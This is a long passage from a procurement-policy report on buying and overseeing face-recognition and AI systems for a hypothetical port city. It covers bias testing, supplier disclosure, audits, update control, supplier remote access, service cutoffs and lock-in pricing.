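The best-known court case on a buyer's duty to test is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police led British trials of live face recognition, using NeoFace Watch software from the Japanese company NEC. According to the judgment, the force used it on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, with watch lists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The force's own procedures capped a watch list at 2,000 images "due to contract restrictions", a limit the law did not impose.

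Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was on no watch list. The lists for the shopping street included 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The system suggested ten matches on the shopping street, and the eight correct ones led to two arrests. At the exhibition it made one correct match and raised no false alerts.

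With the support of the campaign group Liberty, Bridges asked the courts to rule this use of the software unlawful. He lost in September 2019, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds. It found that the rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on watchlists, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient because it assumed that the cameras did not infringe anybody's right to privacy. The judges rejected the argument that the surveillance was disproportionate, since its potential benefits were great and its effect on Bridges was minor. They did not need to decide the remaining ground, about a policy document, because the law requiring one came into force after both events.

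Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty, the ground that matters most to buyers. The duty requires British public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. Because the duty concerns process, the court considered whether the force had taken reasonable steps to find out if the software was biased, and did not decide whether it was.

The force's first defence was that two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree with a match before anyone approached a passer-by. The judges answered that people also misidentify strangers, and that in any case the force could learn nothing about the software from this check.

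The force also had figures from one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts from about a year of use, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. About 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones concerned people he classed as "white north European", and he saw no sign of bias. The court found that this didn't show whether the system was biased, because nobody knew who had walked past without causing an alert. The force had deleted those people's data immediately to protect their privacy. About three of the false alerts concerned people outside Edgell's category. If those people made up 1.5% of passers-by, the system wrongly flagged them at the same rate as everyone else, and if they made up 0.5%, it did so at three times the rate, but three alerts are too few to establish either.

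His figures did differ by sex, with 82% of the alerts for women being false, against 66% for men. Many of the false alerts for women came from two people on the watch lists whom the supplier would call "lambs", meaning their features are so generic that they match many others. This is another reason for the port city to check how many listed photographs cause its false alerts, and to remove those that cause the most.

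Finally, the force relied on NEC. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, said the force could not rule out bias without knowing what data the software had learned from. Paul Roberts, who had worked for NEC, replied that the details were commercially sensitive. He would say only that the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities from around the world. Jain said this was not enough to rule out bias, though he couldn't tell whether the software was biased either. The judges thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force from a duty it could not delegate. They also noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only after Bridges sued.

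The court declared the use of the system unlawful and ordered nothing more. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) stresses that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. The force did not appeal.

The court criticised the force for never having checked for bias "either directly or by way of independent verification", so an outside test might well have been enough even if NEC had kept its training data secret. Such a test would also have been better evidence than the training data, because software trained on balanced data can still make more errors for some groups than for others. The ruling puts the legal duty to check on the buyer, so a British force that signs a contract without a right to test may be unable to meet that duty.

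### What British police have tested since

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their live systems in working conditions, and it published the results in 2023. MCTD, a technology and democracy research centre at the University of Cambridge, noted that at a threshold of 0.6 or above the false positive rate was very low, with no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the laboratory found the software wrongly flagged more Black people than White or Asian people at 0.58 and 0.56. A test result therefore holds only for the thresholds tested. The port city's contract should list the thresholds the police may use, and the auditor should test the matcher at each of them.

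Searches of stored photographs long received less attention. The laboratory found bias in the Police National Database's Cognitec software. That version dated from 2020, and Cognitec had updated the product several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

Police chiefs had known about the facial recognition bias since at least 2024. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only the week before commenting on the findings in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), and called this disappointing. A contract can prevent such a delay by requiring the auditor to send each report to the regulator and the elected council on the day the police receive it.

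The human check that the judges doubted in *Bridges* also turned out to be weak. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match is a lead to check, not evidence, and that some had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). The inspectors also found that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. An audit limited to the software would miss careless searches, so the port city's auditor should also examine a sample of officers' searches.

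The British government plans a law on police use of facial recognition but has not yet put a bill before Parliament. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It also says that from 2027 forces can adopt a new, independently tested algorithm for stored photographs. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said it lacked detail on the watchdog's powers and resources.

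More accurate software also makes bias harder to measure. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that cameras in a recent trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match. At that rate, testers would need nearly 12 million faces from each group to show that the software errs twice as often for one of them. The difference also matters less, since it would mean one more false match for every 500,000 people from that group. The contract could therefore set the smallest gap worth acting on as a number of extra false stops a year. However, the trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests, so a system that matches faces accurately may still not be worth buying.

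### What suppliers report about themselves

Most buyers have no national laboratory to call on, and begin by asking the supplier. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has made this routine with its AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions about a system's purpose, data, performance and governance. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed sheets in *Disclosure or Marketing*. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 on a published transparency scale and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

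Suppliers explained the purpose of their products quite well, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this. However, 22 got the lowest score for describing their training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number for it. None of the suppliers that reported results had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products or repeat the test to check a figure such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

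The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable register, so suppliers treated them partly as advertisements. Suppliers also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain whatever they told a government. Many build on another company's model, so they could not describe its training data. The port city would have the same problem with a reseller.

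The sheets were voluntary, and all nine supplier interviewees worked for organisations with at most 200 staff, so larger firms bidding for a 50-million contract might answer more fully. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation, and one official said a supplier had been more open because it knew the questions weren't a trap. In a tender, the port city could ask for a short public summary and a confidential file for the auditor. The file should give error rates on a dataset the city names, and if the bidder is a reseller, the developer should complete the file.

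### An audit with the records but not the model

Galdón-Clavell's study shows what an outside auditor can learn when the supplier keeps its model closed. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, helps employers fill vacancies using a commercial search platform called TalentClue. An analyst turns the employer's requirements into search terms, TalentClue returns a ranked set of candidates, and the analyst picks a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. It compared the rates at which different groups passed each stage, using an American rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 between two groups' rates as a warning sign.

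A check of overall results would have found nothing wrong, because women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. But in jobs paying €15,000–24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs, and there was no gap against women for part-time jobs. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were missing from the data. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them.

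The overall gap in shortlisting between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded change to the software. An audit in only one of those years would have been misleading about the other. Galdón-Clavell therefore argues for continuous monitoring. Her firm, Eticas, sells audits, but the argument seems right, and it supports repeating the port city's acceptance test.

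The audit could not establish the cause of the gaps. TalentClue's owner did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or disclose any fairness tests it had run. The agency kept no record of the search terms its analysts used or of the candidates the platform left out, and employers did not report what happened to shortlisted candidates. The data also omitted candidates' qualifications and experience, and 24% of records gave no gender. One candidate can appear in many records, so the results are probably less certain than the significance tests suggest.

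Some of these gaps had nothing to do with trade secrets. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did. A log of those filters would have shown whether analysts were screening out women or older people directly, and the agency could have required it in the contract without seeing any code. The equivalent for the port city is a log of every change to the threshold and the watch list, with the name of the officer who made it.

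### Source code and trade agreements

A supplier may claim that trade law protects it from requests for its source code. The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, bars each government from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software owned by a firm from another member country. The CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, has a narrower ban that covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Both rules are meant to stop governments from making foreign firms hand over their technology to enter a market.

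Neither rule prevents the port city from requiring access to source code. Both agreements exclude government procurement from the chapter that contains the ban, and the CPTPP also expressly allows source-code terms in commercially negotiated contracts. The USMCA lets regulators and courts demand code for a specific investigation if they protect it from disclosure.

The exclusion covers a government only when it is buying. A law that made every seller of face-matching software deposit its code with the state, including those that sell only to shops, would set a general condition of sale and could breach the bans. A law that required public bodies to demand code in their own purchases would probably fall within the exclusion. It is unsettled whether the numbers that make up a trained model count as source code. Training data and test results, which a buyer usually needs more, probably don't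 count.

### Secrecy and ways around it

Suppliers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor that obtained a trained model could run it without paying for its development. Criminals with a copy could practise disguises until one worked. The training photographs show real people, and the developer's licence may forbid sharing them. These reasons apply much less to showing the model to an auditor who is bound to confidentiality and reports only the findings than to publishing it or giving it to a city whose records anyone can request.

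The auditor can examine the system on the supplier's premises, so that no copy leaves the building. Britain tried this with Huawei's telecoms equipment from 2010, when security-cleared staff began examining the company's code at a centre that Huawei paid for. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre still could not confirm that the code it examined was the code running in British networks. This is easier to confirm for a trained model, because a standard program can compute a short fingerprint from the model's file that changes if anything in the file changes. The auditor records the fingerprint of the model that passed, and the city compares it with the fingerprint of the model on its own machines.

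Auditors also need to be independent of the supplier. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Of 391 employers that researchers checked, only 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above the 0.80 benchmark, according to the studies Galdón-Clavell cites. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results may also have withheld them. The port city should therefore choose the auditor, pay the fee and publish the error rates whatever they are. The supplier could reimburse the city if the system fails.

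In escrow, the supplier deposits a copy of the system with a neutral third party, which releases it only if a named event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or an unexplained failure. This protects the supplier's secrets in normal use and preserves evidence in case something goes wrong. Source code alone would be nearly useless for a face matcher, because its behaviour comes from the trained model. The deposit has to include the model, the software that runs it and instructions. The auditor should test the deposit by installing it on a clean machine, since an untested one may turn out to be incomplete when the city needs it.

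It makes sense for the port city to tie deeper access to evidence of a problem. The EU's AI Act similarly lets regulators ask for a high-risk system's source code only when documents and tests have proved insufficient. In routine audits, the city's auditor would get outputs, logs and the confidential file. If the matcher fails a test, or the police arrest someone on a false match, the auditor could examine the model on the supplier's premises within, say, ten working days. Bidders are more likely to accept this than an open-ended right to inspect, and the city should ask for it before awarding the contract.

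## Controlling updates, remote access and shutdown

An auditor's report on the port city's matcher applies only to the version the auditor tested, and the supplier will probably update the matcher several times in five years. The connection that delivers these updates may also let the supplier's engineers inspect the system or shut it down.

### How an accepted system becomes a different one

Suppose the matcher passes its acceptance test at the higher threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.01%, or about 100 false alerts a day. In the second year the supplier installs a new version of the model, and the rate rises to 0.03%, though the contract hasn't changed. The police now get about 300 false alerts a day, and checking the extra 200 takes officers nearly seven more hours. If the contract sets no limit on errors, the supplier hasn't breached it. If there is a limit but the city tests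 only once a year, officers could receive about 73,000 extra false alerts before anyone measures the rate.

The new version may be no worse than the old one. Each model scores similarity on its own scale, so a score of 0.6 from the new version doesn't mean the same thing as a 0.6 from the old one. In the invented figures below, the problem is that nobody adjusted the threshold.

| | Old version | New version, same threshold | New version, higher threshold |
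|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| False alerts a day | about 100 | about 300 | about 100 |
| Listed people found, out of 200 | 150 | 165 | 156 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 60% | 35% | 61% |

The city should accept this update and raise the threshold. This would find six more people a day than the old version, with no more false alerts. Leaving the threshold unchanged would find another nine people a day but add 200 false alerts a day. If each false alert leads to a stop, this is worthwhile only if missing a person is more than about 22 times as bad as a false stop.

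An update can also change a default without changing the model. It might reset the match threshold to the factory setting, or make the system start matching smaller and blurrier faces.

Changes to a subcontractor's part are harder to trace. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another, which relies on that score, to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. If the first supplier recalibrates its scores, the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system itself has not changed. In the port city, the camera maker could cause the same problem by releasing software that sharpens images, if the supplier of the matcher had tested it only on unsharpened ones.

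If the language-model assistant runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also retire the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed older models from ChatGPT, then restored one for paying users within days after they complained. Developers usually give business customers more warning, but a city that has written its instructions and tests for one model still has to redo them for the next.

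### An update procedure

The port city could require the supplier to give 30 days' notice of any change that might affect accuracy, including changes to subcontractors' parts. The notice would describe the change, list every default that differs, and include the supplier's own error rates.

During those 30 days, the new version should run alongside the old one on the same camera images, and officers should ignore the new version's alerts. Under the acceptance test formula, it takes about 78,000 faces to distinguish a rate of 0.03% from 0.01%. The city's cameras scan that many in about two hours, but a group that makes up 1% of passers-by takes eight days to reach that number. A two-week run would reveal a tripling of the rate for any group that makes up at least 0.6% of passers-by.

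The live run can't show whom the new version misses, so the city needs its own fixed test set, such as recordings of the 450 volunteers who walked past the cameras for the acceptance test. Both versions process the same recordings, so any difference comes from the software. The city should keep the recordings on its own machines and tell the supplier only the results, because a supplier that had the recordings could tune a version to pass. The city should add new recordings every year as cameras and seasons change, and report results for the old and new recordings separately.

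A named official then approves or refuses the update in writing, based on limits set in the contract, and chooses the threshold at the same time. If silence counts as refusal, a slow official could delay the supplier indefinitely. The contract could therefore make the city pay the extra cost of supporting the old version whenever the city misses its deadline to decide.

The city also needs to be able to return to the old version after an update. The old and new models turn the same photograph into different lists of numbers, so the old model can't use a watch list that the new one has processed. The city should keep the old model and its processed watch list for 90 days, and practise switching back before relying on that option.

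Urgent security fixes can't wait 30 days, so the supplier should be free to install one immediately if it tells the city the same day and changes nothing else. The city can check this by comparing the model's fingerprint and settings before and after. If a fix requires a new model, the city tests the model within two weeks, and the supplier corrects any failure at its own expense.

### Is it safe to hold back updates?

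A supplier could reasonably object that this procedure prevents software from changing when it should. If 50 customers each stay on a different version, its engineers may have to write and test the same security fix 50 times. Old versions also keep their faults. British police were still using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software when the National Physical Laboratory found it biased.

These are good arguments against staying on one version for years, but the procedure delays a sound update by only about a month. Once a version has passed, the contract can require the city to move to it within a year of its release, so that the supplier has few old versions to support. Bidders can also include the cost of that support in their bids. Most security flaws are in the software around the model, which the supplier can fix without replacing the model. If the British forces had been required to test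 each new version on release, they might have found a less biased one years earlier.

The objection is much stronger for a language model that runs on the developer's servers. Keeping an old version available there ties up expensive chips, and the developer may have found that the old version is easier to misuse, so the city can't reasonably expect to keep it for five years. It can ask for a version that won't change without a new name, six months' notice before that version is retired, and access to the replacement during that time. It can also ask for a price cut if the replacement fails the tests that the original passed. If the city buys through a reseller, the reseller would need the same promises from the developer.

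### "Substantial modification" under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which the provider (usually the developer or supplier) must assess against the Act's requirements before selling them. An update after the sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The updated system then counts as new and must be assessed again. Procurement law has its own test for a "substantial change", which protects rival bidders, so an update can count as substantial under one law and not the other.

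The EU's *AI Act* classes remote biometric identification, which includes face matching, as a high-risk use. Since February 2025 it has also banned live matching by police in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in certain serious crimes. A port city in the EU therefore could not use its matcher for live police searches for people with unpaid fines, however well the contract controlled updates.

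The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometrics and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that would help suppliers comply are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one has been published so far, on quality management. Until December 2027, a city that wants control over updates has to get it from the contract.

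After that date, whether an update counts as a substantial modification will depend largely on what the supplier wrote in its first assessment. If the supplier assumed a false positive rate near 0.01%, an update that triples the rate is probably a substantial modification. If it declared in advance that it would replace the model and keep the rate below 0.05%, the same update probably isn't. CERRE, a think tank whose series on the Act has support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. The port city should read each bidder's plan for future changes before the award. It should also keep the right to approve those changes, because the Act doesn't give the buyer a say in a new assessment.

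The city could also become subject to the provider's duties, which pass to whoever makes a substantial modification to the system. CERRE considers it unclear whether a personnel department makes such a modification when it uses the vendor's settings screen to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. Police who lower a matching threshold are in much the same position. The city can reduce this risk by requiring the supplier's assessment to cover every threshold that the contract allows. Guidelines from the Commission's AI Office may settle the question, but the office was still writing them in June 2026.

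### Remote support and the Intellexa leak

Suppliers need some access to repair the systems they sell, but spyware companies usually say they have no access once a government has installed the system. NSO wrote to the EU's data protection supervisor in 2023 that it was "not privy to the data collected" by Pegasus.

Leaked material from a competitor, Intellexa, contradicts that picture in at least some cases. Intellexa sells Predator, which can read a phone's messages, photographs and stored passwords and switch on its microphone. The news organisations Inside Story and Haaretz and the WAV Research Collective obtained internal documents and training videos and published their findings in December 2025. In *To Catch a Predator*, Amnesty International's security specialists analysed a selection and concluded with high confidence that the files were genuine, because they matched what the specialists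 and other researchers already knew about Predator, including unpublished evidence.

The most important item is a training session for support staff, recorded on Microsoft Teams in mid-2023. The instructor uses TeamViewer, an ordinary commercial remote-access program, to enter a system code-named EAGLE_2 that is located on a customer's premises. When a colleague asks whether this is a test environment, the instructor says it is a live customer environment. TeamViewer's control panel shows at least ten code names that Amnesty believes stand for real customers, though some of their systems may no longer have been active. Company records show that Intellexa bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, and around September of that year Amnesty's separate mapping of Predator's servers found seven likely customers.

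For the next 30 minutes, an Intellexa employee browses the customer's logs, some of them from that day. They show a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the link sent to the target and the phone's internet address and software versions, but not its number. They also show two web addresses that imitate Kazakh news sites, which is why Amnesty attributes the system to Kazakhstan. When the employee switches windows, a login page appears with the username already filled in. Amnesty identifies it as the login for the control panel where the customer chooses targets and reads what the spyware collects.

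Amnesty concludes that support staff had access to the network that held targets' messages and photographs. The video supports this, but it doesn't show anyone from Intellexa logging in to the control panel or opening a target's files. The saved username shows that somebody had used the panel from that computer, possibly one of the customer's officers. The video also doesn't show the customer approving the connection, although the customer might have approved such sessions in general. Amnesty accepts that Intellexa needed some remote access for repairs, and says the evidence doesn't prove that the company had access to every customer or at all times.

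Haaretz asked Intellexa whether it could enter customers' systems, and whether customers had approved this. A lawyer for the company's founder, Tal Dilian, replied with a statement that Dilian had "not committed any crime nor operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else". According to CyberScoop's *Intellexa remotely accessed Predator spyware customer systems, investigation finds*, the lawyer called claims to the contrary false and defamatory, and accused journalists of repeating politically motivated reports. The statement doesn't address whether Intellexa's staff could enter customers' systems.

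The customer kept the system in its own building, which seems the safest precaution, but the supplier, Intellexa, still had access through a program running inside. This exposed the government's investigations to a foreign company, and exposed the targets to that company as well as to their own government. The access may also have put Intellexa at legal risk, since a seller that takes part in operating spyware could be liable for its misuse.

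In the port city, remote support should be off until a city employee turns it on for a few hours so that a named engineer can work on a stated fault. The engineer should connect through the city's own gateway to a machine that can reach the fault logs but not the watch list, and the city should record the session. The contract should ban any other remote-control program and treat the presence of one as a serious breach. This will slow some repairs, particularly at night, so the city needs somebody on duty who can open the connection.

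### How Ruter tested its buses

A buyer can test for hidden access without waiting for a leak. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, published the results of such a test in October 2025. It took a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that neither bus could send its camera images over the internet, and that the VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely.

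Yutong's bus had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, that gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. ScandAsia notes that the manufacturer has this access legitimately, for maintenance. But others might be able to exploit such access. Experts had found flaws, since fixed, in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use.

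Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions, not control of the vehicle. Ruter's evidence about what the connection can reach seems stronger, because Ruter examined a bus, while most of Yutong's answer is about how it uses the connection. The test is weaker evidence about Chinese and Dutch manufacturers in general. It covered one vehicle from each, three years apart in age, so the difference could be due to newer technology.

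The bus had only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter could easily isolate it and delay incoming signals to inspect updates before they reached it. Ruter is now building these controls, developing firewalls and tightening its requirements for future purchases. It expects later buses to be harder to secure because their systems will be more closely connected.

The port city could copy the method before it pays. It would put one server and one camera cabinet in a shielded room, record every attempt to connect to the outside, and compare the attempts with the supplier's signed list of devices. Such a test would probably have found the Wi-Fi cards in Lahore's cabinets. The city should then cut the connection and see what stops working. If a program has to confirm its licence with the supplier's server, for example, the supplier can disable it, even if nobody intended that.

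### When a supplier cuts off service

Suppliers may stop a service because its use is disputed, because they leave the market, or because their own government requires it. The best-known dispute about government pressure concerns Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Under the sanctions, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison.

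In May 2025, ICC staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider (Quell (2025), *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft did not respond to the agency's request for comment. On 28 May the company said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. It added, "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC" (Microsoft (2025)). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the same denial to journalists (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*).

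These accounts are compatible, because Microsoft could have disconnected one man and kept serving the court. Microsoft's statement didn't identify who had disconnected him. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the ICC, not Microsoft, had made the decision. He also argued that Microsoft would not stay in business for long if it willingly cut off customers, according to the hearing's transcript, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). The company later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this testimony and asked Parliament to correct it, according to a summary by The Register in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. That weakens the claim that the court acted alone. Lawfare calls the case an ambiguous precedent for fears that a foreign government could shut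 down a service.

Khan lost his account because of a decision in Washington, although his employer was the customer, and for a buyer that matters more than who disconnected him. Milward's commercial argument is sound, but it applies only to what Microsoft does willingly. If the United States sanctioned the port city's police chief, no contract could oblige an American supplier to break the law for him.

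The contract can still limit the damage by requiring the supplier to cut off only the person or service that the order covers and, unless the law forbids it, to give the city the order and the name of whoever carried it out. Milward told the MPs that Microsoft was willing to defend government customers in American courts. A written commitment to do so would be useful, but a lawsuit can take months, and the city would need the system in the meantime.

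The port city's matcher should therefore be able to run disconnected, with a licence that stays valid without contact with the supplier. The city should test this every year by disconnecting the matcher for a weekend. A disconnected matcher gets no security fixes, so it might run this way for months but not for years. If the assistant runs on the developer's servers, it would stop at once, and officers would still need to know how to write up the day's 250 or so alerts by hand.

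## Keeping the ability to change supplier

The port city's supplier can have power over the city without switching anything off. When the five-year contract ends, the city can renew it or move to a rival. If moving costs more than putting up with the present supplier, the city is in what economists call lock-in. CSIS warned in 2019 that Huawei's safe-city customers might become locked in because the equipment is so expensive to replace. With AI systems, much of the cost of switching comes from things other than equipment.

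### What it costs to leave

The UK's Ministry of Defence described what changing supplier would involve in *UK5* (2025), the official notice of a contract it planned to give Palantir without competition. It said another supplier would have to rebuild the software that analyses the ministry's data and get it accredited again at the required security levels. The ministry would also have to retrain its staff, and the change would disrupt military operations already under way. British law allows a direct award when changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties, so lock-in became a legal reason not to hold a competition. The new agreement is worth £240.6 million over three years. The previous three-year agreement, signed in 2022, reportedly cost about £75 million, though the ministry may now be buying much more.

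The port city has similar costs. The table gives invented figures, in millions, for a contract that doesn't cover changing supplier and for one with good exit terms.

| What the city must do to leave | No exit terms | Good exit terms |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the watch list, alert archive and camera links to new formats | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Replace the labels, which are officers' verdicts on past alerts | 1.2 | 0 |
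| Rebuild custom settings and connections to police databases | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Retrain officers and technicians | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Repeat the acceptance test | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Run two systems at once | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 18.0 | 7.0 |

The city can use the labels, which are officers' verdicts on past alerts, to test a rival's matcher on its own cameras. At 250 alerts a day, officers will have judged about 456,000 alerts in five years. If the old supplier keeps those verdicts, judging the alerts again would cost about 1.2 million, at two minutes each and 80 per hour of staff time. The largest cost of switching is running two systems at once, because the city pays the old supplier's 10 million a year until the new system has passed its tests, which could take six months. Contract terms reduce the cost of retraining least, since officers must get used to a different screen whatever the contract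 says.

### The renewal price

Suppose a rival offers to supply the port city for the next five years for 50 million. Moving costs 18 million, so switching would cost the city 68 million in total. The present supplier can therefore charge almost 68 million and still be cheaper. With the exit terms in the table, moving costs only 7 million, so the present supplier has to charge less than 57 million to be cheaper. The exit terms can therefore save the city up to 11 million even if it never changes supplier.

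Lock-in also protects a supplier from better offers. If the rival charged only 40 million for an equally good system, the current supplier could keep the city's contract by charging just under 58 million.

These figures are upper limits, because a supplier doesn't know exactly what switching would cost the city and may care more about a good reference than about an extra few million. Unlike the price of changes during a contract, the renewal price is also open to competition if the city starts looking for other suppliers early enough.

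A supplier that expects a high renewal price has a reason to bid low at first. It could charge 32 million for the first five years and 68 million for the next five, collecting the same 100 million as if it had charged 50 million twice. As with the price of later changes, competition between such bidders could push the first price down towards 32 million and leave the city no worse off over ten years.

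That is too optimistic for most buyers. The port city paid 50 million at the start, so it faces the high second price without having benefited from a low first one. Low opening bids favour whichever bidder can bear losses longest, such as one backed by a state bank. The official who takes credit for a bargain may have left by the time the contract is renewed. American federal procurement rules warn officials about "buying-in", which means bidding below cost in the hope of recovering the money through later changes or follow-on contracts.

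### Nearly free AI for American agencies

The largest recent experiment with introductory prices for AI is OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates offers for the whole federal government. In August 2025 Anthropic offered its Claude assistant to all three branches of government for $1, according to GSA (2025). OpenAI also charged $1 per agency, and Google charged $0.47. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that the AI offers had reached about 3.4 million people by May 2026. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argued that agencies would lose their bargaining power by renewal, mainly because people would have built their work around one assistant and wouldn't want to switch.

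Agencies also didn't know what they would pay later. A month before the offers were due to end, the reseller's page for Google's assistant said only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price, and the page for Claude gave no renewal terms.

OpenAI's new agreement began in October 2026. According to GSA, agencies pay half the usual price per token (the small unit of text by which developers measure use) and have no minimum spend. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then moved to a 40% discount. GSA's *Buy SI* lists the Claude discount until January 2029 and the ChatGPT discount until December 2028. In late November, Google, Perplexity and xAI were still charging less than $1 per agency, under offers that end in February or March 2027.

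The change could be large for a big agency. If 10,000 employees each use $20 worth of tokens a month at the usual price, the agency pays $1.2 million a year after a 50% discount, where it used to pay $1. The bill also grows with use, and Anthropic reports in *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) that use in federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year. Analysts at the research firm Gartner said that usage-based prices make costs hard to predict, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). A discount protects a buyer less than a fixed price does, because the seller can raise the price to which the discount applies. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists most-favoured pricing among the terms of the OpenAI agreement, which gives some protection against this.

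The clearest sign of lock-in came from the US health department, which gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it would buy Claude without an open competition because it needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". Tillipman told FedScoop that this looked like an admission of dependence, and that the department had listed fairly general chatbot functions (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026). The department called the award limited and temporary, and plans to let several suppliers compete for the longer term.

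Still, these agencies are much less trapped than the port city would be. The health department's own Food and Drug Administration began moving its chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini earlier in 2026, after the president's ban on Anthropic. Rivals' near-free offers also limit what any one company can charge. GSA defends the introductory offers as a way for agencies to try new technology before committing to a long purchase, which is reasonable. The mistake was to start the trial without a written price for the period after it, while several companies were competing to get in.

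### Palantir in England, Switzerland and Germany

European governments have made different choices about Palantir, whose software links an organisation's separate databases so that staff can search and analyse them together.

In England, a group led by Palantir won the contract for the health service's Federated Data Platform in November 2023, for up to £330 million over seven years. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the health service committed to only the first three years, to March 2027, and can extend the contract by two years, then one, then one more. It can export its data at any time. It owns the data model and the products it commissions, while Palantir keeps its rights in Foundry, the underlying software. A minister told Parliament that Palantir must also help plan the next tender and move the data to a successor (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2025).

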